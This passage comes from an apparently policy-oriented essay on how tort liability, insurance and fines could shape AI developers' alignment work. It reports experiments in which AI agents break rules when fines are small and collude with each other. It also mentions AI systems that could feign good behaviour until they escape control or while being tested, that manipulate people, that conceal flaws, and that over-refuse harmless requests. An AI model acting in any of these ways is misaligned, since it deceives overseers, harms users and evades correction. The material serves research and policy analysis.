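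Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Courts have accepted that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, so they could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way. He found that AI developers sued over their models' misaligned behavior had argued that they took reasonable precautions, and he found none that had argued the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

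The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It warns that a single failure could cause more harm than any "victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". But such a failure could also bankrupt the developer, and strict liability gives a firm no reason to prevent losses beyond what it can pay.

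Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability when a disaster would cost more than the developer could pay. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. If the more dangerous release is more profitable, a strictly liable developer will choose it, because either disaster would bankrupt the company. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, which would save it from bankruptcy.

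His second example also shows the limits of negligence. A developer with $5 billion faces a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can lower that chance to 1 percent for $10 million, to 0.5 percent for $50 million, or to 0.1 percent for $200 million. For society, the $200 million program is easily the best of the three.

A strictly liable developer would choose the $10 million program, since the $50 million program would cost $40 million more and reduce expected damages by only $25 million. Under a negligence rule, a developer would choose the $50 million program if courts treated it as reasonable care. It would then avoid liability for $50 million, while the $10 million program would cost it $60 million, including expected damages. But if courts required the $200 million program, the developer would have no financial reason to buy it, because it would expect to lose only $100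 million by taking no precautions at all. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt this program too, but on his figures the incentive is too small.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that negligence can produce more care when care takes only effort, but that strict liability produces more when care costs money. Intuitively, a firm heading for bankruptcy pays for precautions partly with money that would otherwise have gone to its victims. Alignment work costs money, so this finding favors strict liability, though the effect is small when disasters are rare. If the chance of bankruptcy is 1 percent, the effect lowers the firm's expected cost of a $500,000 precaution by only about $5,000.

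Strict liability could also discourage developers from releasing useful models. Weil replies that if a model's benefits outweigh its risks, customers should be willing to pay prices that cover the expected damages. This works less well when the people who benefit don't pay the developer. Suppose a developer gives away a model that each year prevents $3 million of cyberattack losses and causes $1 million of harm, even with every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would owe $1 million and earn nothing from the losses it prevented, so it probably wouldn't release the model. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because courts can take such benefits into account.

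### Punitive damages for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after human extinction, and if a lesser disaster bankrupts the developer, victims can collect only what the company has left. Weil therefore proposes awarding punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, when a small harm reveals that the developer was also running an uninsurable risk.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that struggles to find volunteers for a clinical trial and manipulates people into joining, some of whom then suffer terrible side effects. Neither its developer nor the drug company wanted this, and a more capable system with the same tendency might do much more harm. Under Weil's proposal, the damages would reflect both the injuries and that larger risk.

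The proposal depends on how many near misses occur for each disaster. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only 10, punitive damages probably won't give developers enough reason to prevent the most extreme harms.

In the table's example, each near miss costs the company its full $5 million, and the alignment work halves the chance of both near misses and disasters. With 19 near misses for every disaster, the yearly chance of a near miss falls from 38 percent to 19 percent, which saves $950,000. The lower chance of disaster saves the other $50,000.

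But a company could save $950,000 by installing a filter that halved the near misses without making the disaster any less likely. In an online comment, Weil acknowledges that developers might eliminate the near misses without doing much to prevent the disaster. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the risk of the disaster. A judge would then need evidence of how the two risks are connected, which may be very hard to get for a disaster that has never happened.

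Weil also warns that an AI system aware of its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Such a system would cause few near misses, so punitive damages would be least effective against the most dangerous systems.

Developers may also underinvest in safety research because competitors can use the results without paying. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's proposal to also require insurance for advanced systems, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities.

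### Making the developer pay

Developer liability puts the cost of a shared defect on the firm best placed to fix it. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) would base the choice of strict liability for a product on what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He would not apply strict liability to AI financial advisers, because market losses hit many people at once and the adviser can't control them. A model defect can also hit all its users at once, which makes it hard to insure, but the developer can reduce the risk. That is a good reason to make the developer liable, provided it has the money to pay.

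Small developers may not have that money. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, responds to Kevin Frazier's argument that a patchwork of state liability rules would disadvantage them. A capital requirement could also disadvantage them, even if the same rule applied in every state. If only a few large companies could afford to train models, more deployers would rely on each company's models, and a single defect would affect more of them.

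Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer can't easily fix copies already in use or charge the people running them for the risk. Lawmakers could limit the developer's liability to defects present at release, but a claimant would then have to prove that nobody introduced the defect later.

Hyperdimensional would consider shielding developers from liability if they follow industry best practices, or letting AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk. The shield would give developers a clear target, but no financial reason to exceed it. Under a contract, a developer might accept more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. Contracts could also compensate bystanders, such as a traveler who loses a room, but bystanders would have had no say in the terms.

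Those contracts are not meant to cover catastrophes. The newsletter argues that liability alone gives companies a weak incentive to prevent very rare disasters, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs.

A single liability rule may not suit every kind of AI. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different AI losses call for different rules. For example, a legislature could keep negligence liability for a deployer's careless supervision and make developers strictly liable for defects that affect many deployers at once.

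### AI agents that refuse illegal acts

*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes a duty to build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The paper calls an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman". The law would place duties directly on AI agents, but the penalties described in the paper would fall on the people and organizations responsible for the agents.

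O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the ability of AI models to read statutes and court decisions, whereas earlier scholars often assumed that programmers would have to translate each legal rule into code. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethics as the main standard because people agree more about where to find the law, and because courts can settle disputes about what it means.

Courts could encourage this design by treating the use of an AI henchman as automatically careless, so that a victim would not need separate proof of negligence. Ben would then have a reason to pay more for a law-following model, which would give developers a reason to build one. Courts could also award punitive damages against a developer that recklessly failed to do so.

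O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that lawmakers might also extend negligence to purely financial losses when an AI agent acts unlawfully. This could help the customers recover their losses despite the economic loss rule if, for example, the three agents had discovered the flaw and lied to buyers about it. It would not help if the agents had simply made a mistake, because writing faulty code is not usually illegal and a law-following agent might well have written the same flaw.

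Ramakrishnan makes a compatible proposal for negligence cases. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or a deliberate wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could still try to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

These rules would have little effect on a company with only $50,000 to lose, even if every breach counted against it automatically. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this limit and add that illegal acts by AI agents may be hard to detect and their consequences hard to trace. For these reasons, they don't want to rely on liability alone when the stakes are high.

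Liability can also discourage a developer from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan points out that a company's own test results may show that it knew about a risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. A developer that measured how often its AI agent broke the law could create evidence for people who later sue it.

Making the tests compulsory would remove that choice. For high-stakes government uses, O'Keefe and colleagues would allow only AI agents that had passed an evaluation of how reliably they follow the law. They are less sure what to require of private companies, but one option is to make developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and the results of any tests. Such a duty could influence even a developer with too little money to worry about damages, if a regulator could keep the developer's product off the market. But an AI agent that recognized that it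 was being tested might obey the law only during the test.

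## Checking whether liability changes how developers align their agents

The care model predicts that a developer will do more alignment work if it expects to pay for more of the harm its models cause. A direct test would compare how AI models behaved before and after their developers faced a rise in liability, using similar developers that faced no rise as a control. No study appears to have done this. The best-designed research on liability and safety is about implants and doctors. Evidence from AI companies is more relevant, but it is much weaker at separating the effect of liability from other causes.

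### Implants and medical devices

Around 1990, Vitek, a small American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after many of its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the Teflon in the implants. The lawsuits cost DuPont far more than it had earned from the material, and DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling such plastics to makers of permanent implants. A model's developer is in a similar position to DuPont when a deployer like Ben can't pay.

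Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured what followed using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same years. Innovation in implants fell sharply compared with other medical technology, but the suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly.

The suppliers could avoid the risk by leaving a market that had never brought them much revenue, so the lawsuits gave them little reason to invent a safer plastic. An AI developer could likewise forbid hospitals to use its model, which would reduce its liability without making the model better aligned. Giving up AI agents altogether would be harder, because they are a large part of its business. The study also measures innovation rather than injuries, so it does not show whether patients were better off.

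Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves had a more encouraging effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) finds that companies launched fewer new devices in the category a lawsuit concerned, but did not launch fewer in other categories or patent less. Litigation also appeared to lead firms to develop safer devices. Two regulatory changes had made lawsuits more or less likely. One changed what the public could learn about injuries, and the other changed when federal law overrides state law. Estimates based on these changes show a similar decline in new devices, which makes it less likely that something else caused it.

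*Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (2023) cites inventions that reduce risk, such as syringes with retractable needles and drug containers with safety caps. Each prevents a known injury, and a buyer can see that it is there. Developers often do alignment work to prevent behavior that nobody has observed yet, and a buyer can't confirm that work by looking at the model.

### Doctors and malpractice claims

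*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether greater liability risk goes with better care. The studies measured that risk by, for example, the number of claims, the price of insurance and changes in state law (Sage and Underhill, 2020, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*). Most of the 37 found no association. Of the 12 that used measures such as patient safety indicators and patient satisfaction, seven found no association and five found significant associations in some analyses.

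These results may understate how much liability would affect AI developers. Insurers usually pay malpractice claims, and doctors' premiums often depend more on specialty and location than on their own records. A large AI developer may have to pay from its own funds. It can also correct a fault in every copy of a model it runs, while a lawsuit that changes one surgeon's habits helps only that surgeon's patients.

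But more liability does not always produce better care. Doctors may order tests that protect them in court without helping the patient. A developer could similarly protect itself by making its AI agent refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

The standard of care the law sets for doctors may affect treatment more than the damages they might have to pay. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used hospital discharge records to study changes in state law. They found evidence that treatment may improve when the law expects higher clinical standards, but no evidence that it gets worse when a state caps damages. This suggests that courts may improve AI alignment more by specifying what a careful developer must do than by only increasing damages. But doctors have clinical guidelines for many conditions, while alignment has no equally settled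 body of practice for a court to adopt.

### What AI companies changed after lawsuits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September, and in October it announced that it had updated ChatGPT's default model to recognize signs of distress more reliably. The update counts as alignment work because it changed how the model itself behaves, whereas the parental controls are a feature around the model.

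The lawsuit may have hastened both changes, but the dates alone can't prove it. In April, OpenAI had already withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and in early August it had announced reminders to take breaks from long conversations. In September, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into how chatbots affect children. The case also brought a lot of bad publicity, which might have been enough to prompt the changes even if OpenAI had expected to win in court.

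Character.AI made a more drastic change. In November 2025, about a year after the Florida mother sued, it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This resembles the plastics suppliers' decision to leave the implant market. The ban may well protect children, but adults could still talk to the same models.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated, used the same outside lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages, so the eight complaints are not eight independent findings of fault. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). If a judge orders a safeguard, the cause of the change will be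 clear, but it will be evidence of the effect of a court order rather than the prospect of paying damages.

OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to do so (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). It also said that no system is perfect (Stanciuc, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, 2026). A company that can cite its safeguards when it is sued has a reason to build ones that judges and the public can see.

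A document in which a developer said it had trained a model differently because of liability would be stronger evidence than a sequence of dates. Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe their main risks, including legal ones, and Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement. But a warning to investors that lawsuits could be expensive would not show that anyone had changed a model because of them. Internal emails could show this, and claimants can sometimes obtain them through a lawsuit.

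Developers can also limit their liability by contract. According to ConductAtlas, a website that analyzes terms of service, Anthropic's terms leave users with the risk of wrong advice and of errors in automated actions, and require users in the United States to take disputes to individual arbitration and give up class actions. Such terms are common in the software industry, so they are not evidence that a developer was responding to a particular lawsuit.

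Contract terms can still weaken the incentive to do alignment work. In the earlier example of $500,000 of work a year, suppose new terms reduced the developer's expected share of the loss from $60 million to $10 million. The work would then save the developer $100,000 a year instead of $600,000. That is less than the work costs, so the developer would stop paying for it. But the terms would not protect the developer against claims by outsiders, such as a traveler who lost a room or a state attorney general.

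### Insurers' exclusions and questions

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that covers any trained system that can create content, including code, so an AI agent that writes software fits it. Carrier Management (2026) reported that by July insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. Some insurers expressly cover AI risks, but exclusions are more common, according to the law firm Fenwick.

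It is harder to tell how many businesses have lost cover. Insurance News expected the 2026 renewals to give the first real indication. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) points out that other policies, such as cyber insurance or errors and omissions insurance for technology companies, may still pay.

The broadest exclusion applies to general liability policies and removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. If the customers in the booking project had lost only sales, the exclusion would have made little difference, because general liability policies do not normally cover purely financial losses. Ben would have needed errors-and-omissions insurance for those losses, and the insurer would probably have asked what his AI agent was allowed to do.

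An insurance exclusion leaves the cost of an accident with the business that caused it. This gives a large hotel chain more reason to supervise its AI agents, since it has assets to lose. If the business has only $50,000, the exclusion mostly means that the victims go unpaid.

Insurers could encourage care more directly by requiring safeguards before they sell a policy. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* tells businesses to expect closer scrutiny at renewal and suggests strengthening human oversight and approval to prepare. Adversa AI, a security company that stands to gain from such requirements, treats the insurer QBE's list of controls as a guide to what other insurers will require. The list includes access limits, monitoring, audit trails and defenses against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI agent.

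A deployer can add all of these without changing the model. AIUC's red teaming comes closer to testing how an AI agent behaves, but a business that fails may be able to pass by adding a filter or requiring a human to approve each payment. Insurance therefore seems more likely to improve supervision than alignment, unless insurers start charging less for agents that run on better-behaved models.

### Whether AI agents respond to fines

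The A-corp depends on AI agents taking more care when their company could lose money. Several recent experiments test parts of that assumption.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the job of purchasing assistant at an invented company. An environmental regulation required the company to buy from certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. The researchers ran each version of the request 25 times.

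When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven models, though some drops were small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 percent to 34 percent, and returned to 100 percent when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely.

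The small fine equaled the saving, so breaking the rule was profitable on average unless an audit was certain. Gemini 3 Flash's behavior was consistent with this incentive. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of day-care centers, where more parents came late after the centers introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price.

Other information had effects at least as large. When the regulation was worded neutrally and the fine was small, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time, but this rose to 92 percent after it read that another company had been fined. Under the same conditions, every model complied at most 9 percent of the time when the user mentioned an urgent deadline.

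The company was liable for the fine in this experiment, so the experiment tested whether an AI agent takes account of its principal's liability. Some clearly do, but they also detect when the liability is too small to matter. For models like Gemini 3 Flash, Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the size of the fine out of the instructions. The A-corp, however, needs its AIs to be told the size of penalties, since only penalties they know about can deter them.

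In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) penalized the AI agents themselves, though only in points. Two agents checked each other's programming work and earned 10 points for each correct verdict. They were supposed to accept work only after seeing a complete log, but the log was too long to send. Many pairs learned to accept each other's work anyway. Cahyono saved 15 such pairs for each of three models and continued each pair's history under different conditions. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents broke the rule.

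| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards continue, with no penalty | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 10-point penalty, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty and a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unexplained penalty had no significant effect in any model. It may have been too small, because it only cancelled the reward for a correct verdict. But explaining the penalty made a large difference to GPT-6-Luna, which raises a difficulty for the A-corp. Its AIs might see a lower bank balance without learning which act caused it, especially if a court awarded the damages years later.

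Larger losses can stop agents from colluding. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten AI agents, each of which would lose a deposit if another agent reported it for colluding. Without a deposit, they always colluded. At the lowest randomness setting, agents using a Gemini model stopped once the deposit reached 1,000, or ten times the pay for a task, while those using a DeepSeek model needed a deposit of 2,000.

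Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an AI agent losing its own assets, but the threat of loss does not explain the whole result. The first agent to report the others also received their deposits. When the researchers removed that reward, collusion among the DeepSeek agents rose again at very high deposits, reaching 53 percent at a deposit of 4,000. In an A-corp the money belongs to the company, so an AI that reported another would gain nothing unless the company paid it a bounty.

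*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested fines as part of a wider enforcement system. Pairs of AI agents ran competing firms, and a monitoring program could warn, fine or suspend them, or give them credits for good behavior. Severe collusion fell from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent. A written ban without enforcement made no reliable difference. The design does not separate the effect of the fines from the effects of the warnings and credits.

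Fines had much less effect in the pricing game described in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026). Its collusion score runs from 0 for normal competition to 1 for monopoly profits. Two agents running on a small DeepSeek model scored 0.44. When a third agent could fine them, they scored 0.39, a difference well within the margin of error. The fines usually took only a few percent of profits, which is a weak deterrent.

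AI agents may also differ from people in how they respond to punishment by their peers. In a game where players decide how much to pay into a common fund, people contribute about 12 tokens more in the final round if players can punish one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds that AI agents contributed 0.25 to 2.32 tokens less when punishment was possible.

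Some AI agents respond to penalties, most clearly when the penalty is large or comes with an explanation. None of these experiments gave an agent lasting control of money or computing power that it needed for a later goal, which is the situation the A-corp's designers have in mind.

### Alignment work and visible safeguards

In the pricing game, changing the model reduced collusion more than fining it did. The researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied collusion and steered the model away from that pattern. The score fell to 0.01, almost the level of normal competition. Usually only the developer can make this kind of change, which supports making developers rather than AI agents bear the cost of misaligned behavior.

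Liability would not necessarily lead developers to do the work. The closest example is OpenAI's October 2025 update, which addressed a kind of conversation that had already led to a death, a lawsuit and wide press coverage. The other responses mostly changed things around the model, such as who may use it or what parents can control.

One likely reason is that poor alignment is hard to prove. In the purchasing experiment, overall compliance ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 percent across models, and neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's rate. In the pricing game, none of the seven AI models that read the agents' written reasoning, including the model the agents ran on, could reliably tell the versions that colluded from those that competed. The customers in the worked case could therefore obtain every chat log and still be unable to show that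 a model was badly aligned. A developer that expects this has less reason to fear a lawsuit over alignment than a lawsuit over a missing warning.

Behavioral tests could narrow the gap. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that AI agents pass such tests before they make market decisions. The tests would use frequently refreshed scenarios that do not appear on the public internet. A court could also use the results as evidence of what a developer knew or should have known.

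Without tests that a court trusts, the booking tool's developer would probably respond to a lawsuit by adding a scanner for common flaws and telling users to review generated code. Either might have prevented the $2 million loss, but they wouldn't make the model less likely to conceal a flaw it had found.
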